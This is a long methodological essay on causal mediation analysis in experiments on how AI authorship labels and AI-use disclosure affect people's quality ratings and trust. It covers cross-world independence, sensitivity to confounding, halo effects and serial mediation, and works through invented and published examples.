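Even if researchers could set raters' beliefs at will, more randomization would not remove the need to assume cross-world independence. An experiment that randomized both the label and the belief would show the average of Y(1, m) for each belief m, and one that randomized only the label would show how common each value of M(0) is. Neither would show which values of Y(1, m) and M(0) occur together in the same rater. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes cross-world independence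 as the assumption needed to link the results of two such experiments.

The two-answer example shows how much can depend on that link. Under the AI label, calling the text careful goes with one extra point of quality. If care adds exactly one point for everyone, NIE(1) is −0.4. Now suppose care adds only 0.4 points for the 70% of raters who would call the text careful under the human label, and 2.4 points for the other 30%. The average is still 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2.4 = 1. Suppose also that the raters who call the AI-labeled text careful are a random cross-section of all raters, so that nothing, including leniency, confounds belief and rating within the AI group. Both experiments would then give the same results as before. But if the AI-label raters held their human-label beliefs, care would add only 0.4 points for each of the 70% who called the text careful. Their group's mean would be 4.0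 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 4.28, compared with the 4.3 they actually gave, so NIE(1) would be +0.02 instead of −0.4.

Statisticians agree that this assumption cannot be tested but disagree about how much that matters. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) adds that it cannot be verified, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) separates it from the condition that applies within a single world and calls it the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions. Pearl grants that the assumptions are untestable but considers them close to the ones researchers make whenever they rule out common causes. In his models, cross-world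 independence follows if the unmeasured causes of the belief are independent of the unmeasured causes of the rating. They are not independent in the example, because how much care affects a rater's rating is tied to how readily she attributes care to a person.

A researcher can instead ask what would happen if each AI-label rater were given a belief drawn at random from those of human-label raters with the same covariates, rather than the belief she would have held under the human label. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that researchers can estimate these "randomized interventional" effects without any cross-world condition. The formula is the same as the one above, so the estimate in the example stays at −0.4.

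The interventional effect no longer describes what happens inside individual raters. In the earlier example, the label changes beliefs about care only among raters who ignore care when they judge quality. The true indirect effect is zero for every rater, but the interventional effect is −0.3, because drawing beliefs at random assigns low beliefs about care to raters who do consider care when they judge quality.

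*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes *separable effects*, another alternative that needs no cross-world independence. The researcher has to imagine splitting the treatment into two components that could be changed separately, one acting on the mediator and the other directly on the outcome. For an AI label, these might be a statement about how the text was produced and the word "AI" alone, if readers drew conclusions about care only from the statement. Many researchers still use natural effects. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) accepts the criticism of the cross-world assumption but estimates natural effects because they are so widely used, treating them as descriptions rather than guides to intervention.

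### The exchange between Pearl and Imai and colleagues

In a 2014 debate in *Psychological Methods*, Pearl argued that sequential ignorability is stricter than necessary. He would let researchers use one set of covariates to remove confounding between treatment and mediator and another for the outcome, whereas sequential ignorability requires a single set for everything. He drew causal diagrams in which adjusting for each of two covariates separately works, but adjusting for both at once creates a new bias. He also showed that the treatment need not be as good as random given any one set of covariates.

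Imai, Keele and colleagues, in *Comment on Pearl*, replied that the difference between the two sets of assumptions seldom matters in practice. They proved that the two sets are equivalent when the researcher randomizes the treatment, as in most experiments on AI labels. Pearl's weaker conditions can help in observational studies, for example if users choose for themselves whether to read AI-written answers. But then the researcher has to know which covariates confound which relation, and Imai and colleagues doubted that social scientists often know this. They recommended adjusting for all pre-treatment covariates if treatment and mediator are plausibly as good as random given those covariates. If the causal structure is uncertain, they recommended repeating the analysis under several plausible structures.

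Pearl (2014), in *Reply to Commentary by Imai, Keele, Tingley, and Yamamoto*, accepted the equivalence for randomized treatments. He rejected as circular Imai and colleagues' claim that irrelevant covariates do no harm when treatment and mediator are as good as random, because adding a covariate can destroy that randomness. Suppose people join a writing forum either because they respect craft, which makes them see care in a text, or because they like experimental prose, which makes them rate the text highly. Even if the two traits are unrelated in general, they will be negatively related among members, because a member who lacks one probably has the other. Adjusting for membership would therefore link perceived care to ratings where no link existed. Pearl wrote that "no mortal can judge its plausibility without the aid of graphs", referring to the assumption that treatment and mediator are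 as good as random.

When a study randomizes the label, choosing between the two sets of conditions makes no difference. Pearl's warning about covariates still applies, and both sets include the cross-world assumption.

### A world in which the belief does nothing

An invented world shows what a failure of the ignorable belief looks like in data. Let U be a rater's leniency, and let e₁ and e₂ be everything else that affects her answers. U, e₁ and e₂ are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out the constants, which don't affect the slopes:

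M = −0.8T + U + e₁

Y = −0.6T + U + e₂

M does not appear in the equation for Y, so perceived care does not affect quality ratings. The true indirect effect is zero, and the true direct effect is −0.6.

A computer assigns T at random, so regressing M on T gives a = −0.8, and regressing Y on T gives the total effect, −0.6. Among raters who saw the same label, only U, e₁ and e₂ vary, and they determine b:

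Variance of M = 1 + 1 = 2

Covariance of M and Y = variance of U = 1

b = 1/2 = 0.5

The product ab is −0.4, and c′ is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. These equal the estimates from the invented study, where they looked like evidence that two thirds of the penalty came from beliefs about care.

The estimated direct effect is too small because the regression compares AI-label raters with less lenient human-label raters. The AI label lowers the care score by 0.8 points, so an AI-label rater who gives the same score as a human-label rater would have scored 0.8 points higher without the label. On average, half of that gap is leniency, because leniency accounts for half of the variance in M. The AI-label raters are therefore 0.4 points more lenient than the human-label raters they are compared with, which offsets 0.4 points of the penalty. Pearl's reply gives a clearer example, in which M = T + L and Y = L.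 The treatment has no effect on Y, yet people with M = 0 have Y = −1 if they received the treatment and Y = 0 if they did not. The difference arises because selecting people with equal values of M selects different values of L in the two groups, whereas fixing M by intervention would leave L unchanged.

A larger study would not reveal the problem. Consider a second world in which care does affect quality:

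M = −0.8T + e₁, with e₁ of variance 2

Y = −0.2T + 0.5M + e₂, with e₂ of variance 1.5

Within each label, M and Y again have variance 2 and covariance 1. If all the error terms are normally distributed, the two worlds produce the same distribution of labels, care ratings and quality ratings, so no statistical test on those three variables can distinguish them. But if a publisher persuaded readers that a text had taken more care, a one-point rise in perceived care would add half a point to the quality rating in the second world and nothing in the first.

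### Measuring how much confounding would remove the effect

Since the data cannot rule out a confounder, Imai and colleagues proposed calculating how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Their *sensitivity parameter*, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the error in the mediator equation and the error in the outcome equation, when both equations describe causes rather than associations. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is 0. Leniency makes ρ positive because it is part of the error in both equations.

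In the model without an interaction, the indirect effect for any assumed value of ρ is:

NIE = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Among raters who saw the same label, s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of the rating and the belief, and r is the correlation between rating and belief. A researcher can estimate all of these, and a, from the data. The formula reduces to ab at ρ = 0 and gives zero exactly when ρ equals r.

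In the invented study both variances are 2, so s_Y / s_M is 1, and r is 1/2. The formula becomes −0.8 × [0.5 − ρ√(0.75/(1 − ρ²))]. At ρ = 0.5 the square root is √(0.75/0.75) = 1, so the bracket is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
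| 0.6 | +0.12 | −0.72 |

If the belief has no effect, the errors are U + e₁ and U + e₂. Their correlation is 1/2, so a researcher who knew ρ would recover the true indirect effect, which is zero. Because of chance error, with 400 raters the 95% confidence interval around the indirect effect starts to include zero when ρ is a little above 0.4.

A correlation between errors is hard to judge, so Imai and colleagues also express ρ through shares of variance. For a single confounder, ρ² is the share of the mediator's error variance it explains multiplied by the share of the outcome's error variance it explains. In the invented study, leniency would have to explain half of each to reduce the indirect effect to zero. If it explained 40% of each, an indirect effect of −0.10 would remain. A confounder that explained less than 25% of one could not reduce the effect to zero even if it explained all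 of the other.

A version of Imai, Keele and Tingley's formula that allows for an interaction gives a rough estimate of the ρ at which the indirect effect in Todasco and Cesare's study would be zero. Under the AI label, perceived writing time and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.37, so the threshold for that label is a ρ of about 0.37. A trait that explained 37% of the leftover variance in each answer would be enough to reach it. The threshold is uncertain because there were only 78 readers, and the 95% interval around the correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.55.

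Published sensitivity analyses have given very different thresholds. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalyzed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally and then rated their tolerance of the Klan's speeches and rallies. Some saw the rally presented as a free-speech issue and others as a threat to public order. The public-order version made public order seem more important, which lowered tolerance by an estimated 0.51 points. For that effect to be zero, ρ would have to be −0.68. They worried most about confounding by political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to be more sympathetic to groups like the Klan, which would make ρ positive and the true effect even more negative than the estimate.

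Imai, Keele and Tingley examined a trial with 1,801 unemployed workers, in which a job-search workshop seemed to reduce depression slightly by raising confidence. The indirect effect would be zero at a ρ of −0.165 with the workshop and −0.245 without it. The confidence intervals already included zero at about −0.06 and −0.09, so a weak confounder could account for the result.

A high threshold can depend on the model's assumption that relationships are linear. For the Klan experiment, Imai and colleagues also ran an analysis that assumed no particular shape for the relationships and used only high and low categories. They allowed the share of people with each pattern of potential responses to differ between those with high and low concern for public order who saw the same broadcast. Once they allowed a difference of about 2 percentage points in any one pattern, they could no longer tell from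 the data whether the indirect effect was negative. The two analyses measure confounding differently and cannot be compared directly, but Imai and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent robustness could come from the model rather than the evidence.

No sensitivity analysis can show the true value of ρ. Imai and colleagues proved that, in the linear model with a randomized treatment, the data are compatible with every value of ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size. Their method also covers only confounders that exist before the treatment, not those that the label affects.

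### What earlier measurements can repair

The best remedy for leniency is to measure it before showing the label. A researcher could ask every rater to judge some unrelated, unlabeled texts and add the average score to both regressions as a covariate. If this score captured U perfectly, the regression in the world without a belief effect would compare equally lenient raters who saw the same label. Among those raters, M and Y would be unrelated, so b would be 0.

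A real score contains noise, so adjusting for it leaves some confounding. Suppose that one baseline rating equals U plus an independent error of variance 1. Among raters with the same baseline rating, U still has a variance of 0.5. The slope b becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33, and the estimated indirect effect is −0.27, so one baseline text removes only a third of the bias. Averaging four such ratings reduces the remaining variance of U to 0.2, which gives b = 0.2/1.2 = 0.17 and an indirect effect of −0.13. With nine texts, the indirect effect is −0.07. Researchers can also ask about mood and attitude to AI, and test skill in the subject, before the main task.

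The timing matters because the label may change the answers. Someone who has just read a dull story labeled as AI writing may report a worse attitude to AI than she would have before reading it. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) point out in their guide for applied researchers, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, that statistics generally cannot show whether a variable is a confounder, a mediator or a common result of other variables. Researchers have to decide this in advance from what they know about the subject.

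Earlier measurements cannot remove unmeasured confounding, and no list of covariates guarantees cross-world independence. Earlier measurements also do not help if the influence is reversed and raters see care in a text because they have already decided that it is good.

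## Reported beliefs as causes of a rating or by-products of it

A mediation analysis of ratings relies on the beliefs that raters report, usually within minutes of giving the rating. *Meaningful mediation analysis* (2017), a tutorial for consumer researchers, describes six conditions that the correlation between mediator and outcome must meet before a causal reading is plausible. Two of them are that the mediator influences the outcome, rather than the reverse, and that the two are distinct. Fiedler and Harris (2018), in *Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests*, searched for mediation analyses published in 2015 and found that the vast majority considered no other causal model.

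Apart from a confounder such as leniency, four things can make the slope b misleading:

```
Y → M               halo effect: the overall judgment shapes the reported belief
M ← J → Y           overlap: both questions measure the same judgment, J
question → M → Y    measurement effect: asking creates or alters the belief
M ← S → Y           response style: a habit of answering, S, affects both answers
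```

### The halo effect

A reader's dislike of an AI-labeled story may lead her to report that little care went into it. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, in which an overall judgment influences judgments of particular attributes. Asking about care before quality does not prevent it, since she may have made up her mind while reading.

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that correlations cannot show that a halo exists, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. So they ran an experiment in which 118 students each watched one of two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students liked the warm version more, by 5.48 to 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Their opinions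 of his mannerisms and accent shifted in the same direction. He might have smiled more when acting warm, so the researchers showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both.

The students did not notice that liking him had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said it had not. When the researchers asked other students whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less. A rater who says she marked a text down because it seemed careless may also have cause and effect backwards, so her explanation is poor evidence of which came first.

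A better test changes the overall judgment without changing the attribute. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this with AI outputs, although they designed the comparison mainly as an attention check. They showed crowdworkers pairs of texts, most of them written by four language models, and asked them to mark ten kinds of error. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. This first experiment covered 900 outputs and 4,440 annotations.

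In some pairs, one answer was the model's reply to a different prompt. Raters scored this irrelevant answer below the other one more than 97% of the time, as they should have. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither property depends on the prompt, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request and to check them on Wikipedia or Google. Raters did not penalize the mismatched answers for repetition, refusal or formatting, so they were not marking down everything.

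Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and let it guide their search for errors. Some raters may instead have understood "factually incorrect" to include a true statement that failed to answer the question. In either case, a mediation analysis of the mismatch could attribute part of the fall in quality to factual errors that the answers did not contain.

*Mediation analysis revisited* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) recommends rerunning the analysis with the mediator and outcome swapped. In the invented study, the swapped analysis estimates that the AI label lowers perceived care by 0.3 points through quality and by 0.5 points directly. Kim and colleagues would take the direct effect as evidence against a halo. It does suggest that the label affected care other than through quality. But the label could have lowered care and quality separately, with a halo producing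 the entire correlation between them.

*Measuring evidence for mediation in the presence of measurement error* (Laghaie and Otter, 2023) proposes a stricter test and recommends it especially when researchers asked for the rating first. The test requires a reliable total effect and strong evidence that the label does not predict the rating among people with the same belief. It can support only full mediation, so if care really mediated two thirds of the penalty, as the invented study estimates, the study would fail the test with a large enough sample.

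### Two questions about one judgment

If raters use "genuine" and "good" to express the same opinion, a label that changes that opinion will change both ratings. A regression may then appear to show that perceived genuineness mediates the label's effect on rated quality, even though the researcher has measured the same opinion twice.

Published studies disagree on whether a perception such as authenticity helps to explain the AI penalty or is part of it. Raj and colleagues treated authenticity as a mediator of the penalty. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked readers whether the narrator sounded authentic and counted the answer as one of seven parts of their quality index.

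The amount of overlap depends on the questions. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports correlations between people's ratings of machine-written text on different criteria. Most were moderate or low, but interestingness and enjoyability correlated at 0.76 in dialogue. Random error in the answers lowers these correlations. If each answer had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the underlying opinions would be 0.76/0.8 = 0.95, and it would make little sense to call one the cause of the other.

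However, good texts tend to be good in several ways, so a high correlation does not prove overlap or a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes most of the raw correlation between trait scores to real differences in ability. Adjusting for these differences is difficult. For the same human raters, the audit's adjusted measure of halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when calculated from human scores alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when the calculation included AI scores.

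A researcher can test whether ratings of care and quality overlap by including texts that should score differently on the two. A clumsy poem that someone obviously labored over should score high on care and low on quality, and a good joke might do the reverse. If the two scores rise and fall together even on these texts, the researcher should treat them as two measures of one outcome.

Researchers can also reduce overlap by withholding information from raters. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between systems that turned structured data into sentences. People who rated quality saw the data as well as the sentence. Those rating naturalness saw only the sentence, so they could not mark it down for misstating the data.

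### Asking as a treatment

Many readers may not think about how much care went into a text until a researcher asks. They then form an opinion and may use it when they rate quality. In that case b can be a real causal effect, but only for people who have answered the question, which ordinary readers are never asked.

*Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* measured a similar effect outside AI. In three large field studies, answering a survey brought consumers' behavior closer to their intentions. The correlation between their intention to buy something and their later purchases was on average 58% greater among surveyed consumers than among similar consumers who had not been surveyed.

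Hosking and colleagues tested whether checking AI outputs for errors changes the quality scores people give them. They compared scores from people who had used an error checklist with scores from people who had not seen it. For almost every kind of error, the checklist users' error marks correlated more strongly with their own scores than with the other group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist had primed its users. But a halo effect or a shared response style could also explain the stronger correlation, because the same people gave both the error marks and the scores. Comparing both groups' scores with error marks from a third group would be a cleaner test.

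The two groups gave nearly the same average quality scores, differing by at most 0.13 points for any of the five sources of text. If the checklist influenced raters, it changed what their scores depended on but hardly changed how harsh they were. A researcher who compared only average ratings with and without the belief question could therefore miss a measurement effect.

Researchers can test this more fully by randomly assigning raters to answer the belief question first, the quality question first, or only the quality question. If the label's effect on quality ratings differs between raters who answer the belief question first and those who never answer it, asking about the belief changes that effect. Comparing b between the two groups that answer both questions shows whether their order matters. *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis* (2021) found in a replication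 exercise that order can change the conclusion about mediation even when the treatment effect is similar, and it recommends randomizing the order in most cases.

Asking about the belief first can alter the rating, and asking for the rating first can alter the reported belief, so no fixed order is safe. Kim and colleagues note that researchers commonly measure the mediator last. Testing whether b differs between the two orders also requires a large sample. With 200 raters in each order and the slopes of the invented study, the difference would have to be about 0.24, half of b itself, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

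### Response style

Some people choose high numbers on any scale or agree with any statement. This habit differs from leniency, because a lenient rater actually thinks well of the texts, but both distort b in the same way. In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) review the wider problem of distortions caused by the measurement method, which they consider widespread and hard to fix.

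A researcher can test whether people tend to agree with any statement by asking them about both "the author took care" and "the author was careless". Someone who agrees with both is responding to the format rather than the content. Reverse-scoring the second answer and averaging it with the first largely cancels out the effect of this tendency on the score.

Another test is to add a question that should have nothing to do with care or quality, such as how much the rater likes the typeface. Suppose the answer correlates at 0.2 with both care and quality among raters who saw the same label, and response style is the only reason. In the invented study, care and quality correlate at 0.5, so style would account for 0.2 of that. The corrected slope is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375, which reduces the indirect effect from −0.40 to −0.30. This correction assumes that style affects all three answers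 equally and that opinions about the typeface are unrelated to the others.

A researcher can avoid the problem altogether by having different people supply the two answers.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues' second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs for quality, a separate group marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Together, the three groups produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs.

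A model told to sound confident may also make different claims, so the crowdworkers' marks alone were not enough to identify a bias. The three researchers therefore checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group marked an output as factually wrong.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

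*Excludes refusals to answer, which rose from 3.5% of outputs without an instruction to 24% with the cautious one.*

The crowdworkers marked fewer errors in more assertively worded answers, but the researchers found more. Someone who had only the crowdworkers' marks would have concluded that assertive answers were more accurate.

The researchers' percentages are based on few outputs. They correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, which gives a rough 95% interval of −3 to +27 percentage points for the difference. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones (interval about 2 to 32). The evidence that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that assertive answers contain more errors. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own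 marks are not strictly unbiased.

Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness scores and 0.53 with complexity scores. Hosking and colleagues say the causal direction is hard to determine, because assertive answers may be better or people may see good answers as more assertive. The hidden instructions only partly resolve this question. Cautious instructions produced the lowest quality scores, but they also produced more refusals and shorter answers, which could have lowered the scores regardless of tone.

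Because separate people gave the two scores, no individual's response style can explain the correlation. Write a and q for the assertiveness and quality that a typical rater perceives in an output, and s for a rater's style. If rater i scores assertiveness and rater k scores quality, the scores are A = a + sᵢ and Q = q + sₖ. If style is unrelated to the outputs that people happen to rate:

Cov(A, Q) = Cov(a, q) + Cov(sᵢ, sₖ)

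The last term is the variance of style if the same person gives both scores, and zero if two unrelated people give them. Using separate groups of raters also prevents one question from influencing the answer to another, which is why Hosking and colleagues blocked participants from doing more than one type of annotation.

Having separate groups rate assertiveness and quality does not remove a halo effect that readers share. Someone scoring assertiveness still reads the whole answer and may find it more assertive because it is good. People in the quality group read the same good answer, so the impression contributes to both a and q.

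When one group reports beliefs and another gives ratings, b (the path from belief to rating) has to be estimated from differences between outputs. The estimate can show whether outputs that seem more assertive to one group get higher scores from the other, but not how a person's belief affects their own rating. A study that used only one text could not estimate b this way.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the AI's explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. Both changed people's confidence in the answers, and longer explanations raised it even when the answers were no more accurate. Since the questions had known answers, the researchers could compare these beliefs with whether the AI was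 correct.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured whether people would rely on an answer, rather than asking them to rate it, and found that they overrelied on answers in several languages.

AI judges, by contrast, may prefer hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found 1.48 times as many hedging expressions in the answers that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, preferred as in those it rejected. The paired answers were similar in length, but the hedged ones may also have been more accurate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

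### Ratings compared with payment

Even a well-supported explanation of a rating may not explain what people do. Abel and Johnson had 654 Americans read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. All of them read a short biography of Brown, and half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story. The other half had good reason to think Brown had written it.

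Partway through the story, participants were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of transcription work they would do for it. A computer then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending and paid the drawn price, so people had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. They rated the content only afterwards.

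The AI label lowered the quality index by 0.28 standard deviations. The average payment offer differed between the groups by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and the average work offer by 0.04 minutes. Reading time was about 2% shorter under the AI label, but this difference was not statistically significant. Of the participants, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the label lowered the quality index by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to their offers.

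These results are compatible with a link between ratings and payments. People whose quality index was one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If that relation were causal, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in the index would reduce offers by about 1.3 cents. Judging from the published p-value, the 95% interval for the difference in offers extends about 2.2 cents either side of the estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. The label may have had no effect on offers, or it may have lowered them by about 1.3 cents.

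Payment for the ending also measures something different from an opinion of the beginning, since a reader may want to know what happens in a story she thinks is badly written. Reading time is an incomplete measure of attention. People in the AI group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who said a particular line, even though they spent about as long reading.

A behavioral outcome reduces some of the problems with reported beliefs. A habit of choosing high numbers has less influence when high numbers cost money, and an offer of payment is unlikely to be just a reworded question about authenticity. Abel and Johnson also asked for the offers before the content ratings, so the rating questions could not have altered the offers, though the offers could have influenced the ratings.

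The outcome a study measures should depend on the decision it is meant to inform. A publisher who wants to know whether an AI label will reduce sales should measure purchases, because the label may lower ratings without noticeably affecting sales. A developer who trains a reward model on ratings has good reason to study the ratings themselves, even if the same people would have paid just as much for the answers they marked down.

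## Several beliefs at once, side by side or in a chain

An AI label can make a text seem careless, insincere and unusual all at once. When Raj and colleagues tested eight such beliefs one at a time, the indirect effects added up to more than six times the label's total penalty. Putting several beliefs into one model removes this double counting, but the researcher must then specify how the beliefs affect one another.

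### Parallel and serial mediation

In *parallel mediation*, the label changes each belief separately, and each belief affects the rating. With two beliefs, and leaving out the constants, the regressions are:

M₁ = a₁T + e₁

M₂ = a₂T + e₂

Y = c′T + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + e₃

The indirect effects are a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and the total effect is c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

In *serial mediation*, the first belief also helps to produce the second. Only the second equation changes:

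M₂ = a₂′T + dM₁ + e₂

The label can now reach the rating by four routes:

| Route | Effect |
|---|---|
| T → M₁ → Y | a₁b₁ |
| T → M₂ → Y | a₂′b₂ |
| T → M₁ → M₂ → Y | a₁db₂ |
| T → Y | c′ |

The slope a₂′ is the label's effect on the second belief among raters who hold the same first belief. Since a₂ = a₂′ + a₁d, the serial model splits the parallel model's a₂b₂ into a₂′b₂ and a₁db₂. Both models use the same regression for the rating, so b₁, b₂ and c′ are the same in both.

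Suppose the researcher in the invented study also asks how sincere the author seemed, and the AI label lowers care and sincerity by 0.8 points each. Among raters who saw the same label, each belief has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with quality and with the other belief. Tested alone, each belief has a slope of 0.5 and an indirect effect of −0.40. The two indirect effects add up to −0.80, although the whole penalty is only −0.60.

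With both beliefs in the regression, each slope falls to 1/3. The slope for care was steeper before because raters who saw one more point of care also saw half a point more sincerity, and 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The parallel model therefore gives each belief an indirect effect of −0.27 and leaves a direct effect of −0.07. The serial model's answer depends on which belief the researcher puts first:

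| Route | Care first | Sincerity first |
|---|---|---|
| Label → care → rating | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Label → sincerity → rating | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Label → first belief → second belief → rating | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Label → rating | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Both columns describe the same 400 raters and fit their answers equally well. Routes through care account for −0.40 of the penalty if care comes first and −0.27 if sincerity comes first. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* cautions that researchers may be unable to verify the order with cross-sectional data, which are collected at one point in time.

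Overlapping beliefs are also hard to separate. In the creative-writing experiments, the perceptions of meaningfulness and emotional response correlated at 0.77. At that correlation, a study needs about two and a half times as many raters to estimate each slope as precisely as it could if the two perceptions were uncorrelated.

### The penalty for disclosing AI use

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona describe 13 experiments in which participants consistently had less trust in people and organizations that disclosed using AI in their work. Ober (2025), in a university news article titled *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers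 fell by 20%. Saying that a person had reviewed the AI's work did not prevent the drop. Trust fell further if someone else exposed the AI use.

The 2025 paper attributes the penalty to a loss of *legitimacy*, the perception that someone's conduct is proper or appropriate in its setting. Three experiments, Studies 6 to 8, support this. But legitimacy is a broad judgment, and a manager who wants to keep her staff's trust would need to know exactly what seemed improper.

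*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) therefore divides legitimacy into three narrower beliefs. *Typicality* is how normal the person's work practices seem, *commitment* is how dedicated the person seems to the job, and *authenticity* is how genuine the person seems.

Schilke and Reimann first checked this division with written interviews about a human resources manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of 130 people, 76 had concerns about her disclosure and explained how it might violate each kind of legitimacy. ChatGPT then scored their answers from 1 to 10 for each belief, and the researchers reviewed the scores. Authenticity averaged 7.89 in answers about moral legitimacy and no more than 3.01 in answers about the other kinds. However, the question had defined moral legitimacy as doing "the right things" and being "sincere", so people may have been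 repeating its wording. The researchers recommend that future studies also collect unprompted reactions.

They expected the three beliefs to form in sequence. On their account, people notice quickly and with little effort that a practice is unusual, which makes them think harder about whether the person is committed and authentic:

```
disclosure → typicality → commitment   → trust
disclosure → typicality → authenticity → trust
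```

To test this, they asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. A computer assigned each participant to one of two versions. One showed that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the other showed a loading wheel and did not mention AI. Participants then rated the director's typicality, authenticity and commitment, and finally how much they trusted him.

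Mean trust was 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without, a difference of −0.43. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about −0.82 to −0.04, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The condition without disclosure omitted any mention of AI rather than stating that the director wrote the letter himself.

### Why the three estimates cannot be added

Schilke and Reimann tested each belief in a separate mediation analysis, with bootstrap intervals. The last two columns follow from their estimates and the total effect.

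| Belief | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | −0.37 (−0.61 to −0.16) | −0.06 | 86% |
| Commitment | −0.63 (−0.89 to −0.37) | +0.20 | 147% |
| Authenticity | −0.52 (−0.77 to −0.27) | +0.09 | 121% |
| Sum | −1.52 | | 353% |

The three indirect effects add up to about 3.5 times the total effect. If they were separate parts of that total, disclosure would also have to raise trust by 1.09 points through other routes for the total to be −0.43. That is more than one standard deviation of trust, and nothing in the study suggests an increase that large.

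Overlap between the beliefs is a more plausible explanation, and it can arise in two ways. The first is that the beliefs form a chain. If an unusual practice makes the director seem uncommitted, and this lowers trust, separate analyses will include that loss of trust in the indirect effects through both typicality and commitment. Both estimates could be correct, but adding them would count the loss twice.

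The second possibility is that the estimates are wrong. When commitment is the only mediator in a regression, its estimated effect also picks up the effects of anything that tends to accompany it, including authenticity. Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* that a hidden common cause of two mediators violates sequential ignorability in the separate analyses, even when no mediator affects another. A participant's general opinion of bosses could be such a cause. If it also affects trust directly, putting all three beliefs in one model would not fully remove the bias.

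### The evidence for a chain

Schilke and Reimann fitted the chain as a serial model in PROCESS and found the indirect effects they had predicted. They also ran an exploratory parallel model, in which typicality had almost no association with trust once commitment and authenticity were in the regression (slope 0.02, standard error 0.05). They take this as a sign that typicality affects trust through the other two beliefs.

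A chain would produce this result, but the parallel model does not test the chain independently. Both models use the same regression for trust, so the slope of 0.02 appears in both.

Typicality's near-zero slope is also consistent with other causal explanations. For example, disclosure might make the director seem less committed, and people who think him uncommitted might then describe his practices as odd. Typicality would then have no influence on trust. Its slope would still be near zero with commitment in the regression, and a separate analysis of typicality would still find a negative indirect effect. The theory that people judge typicality first makes the chain plausible, but readers might find a dismissal letter written by ChatGPT insincere just as quickly.

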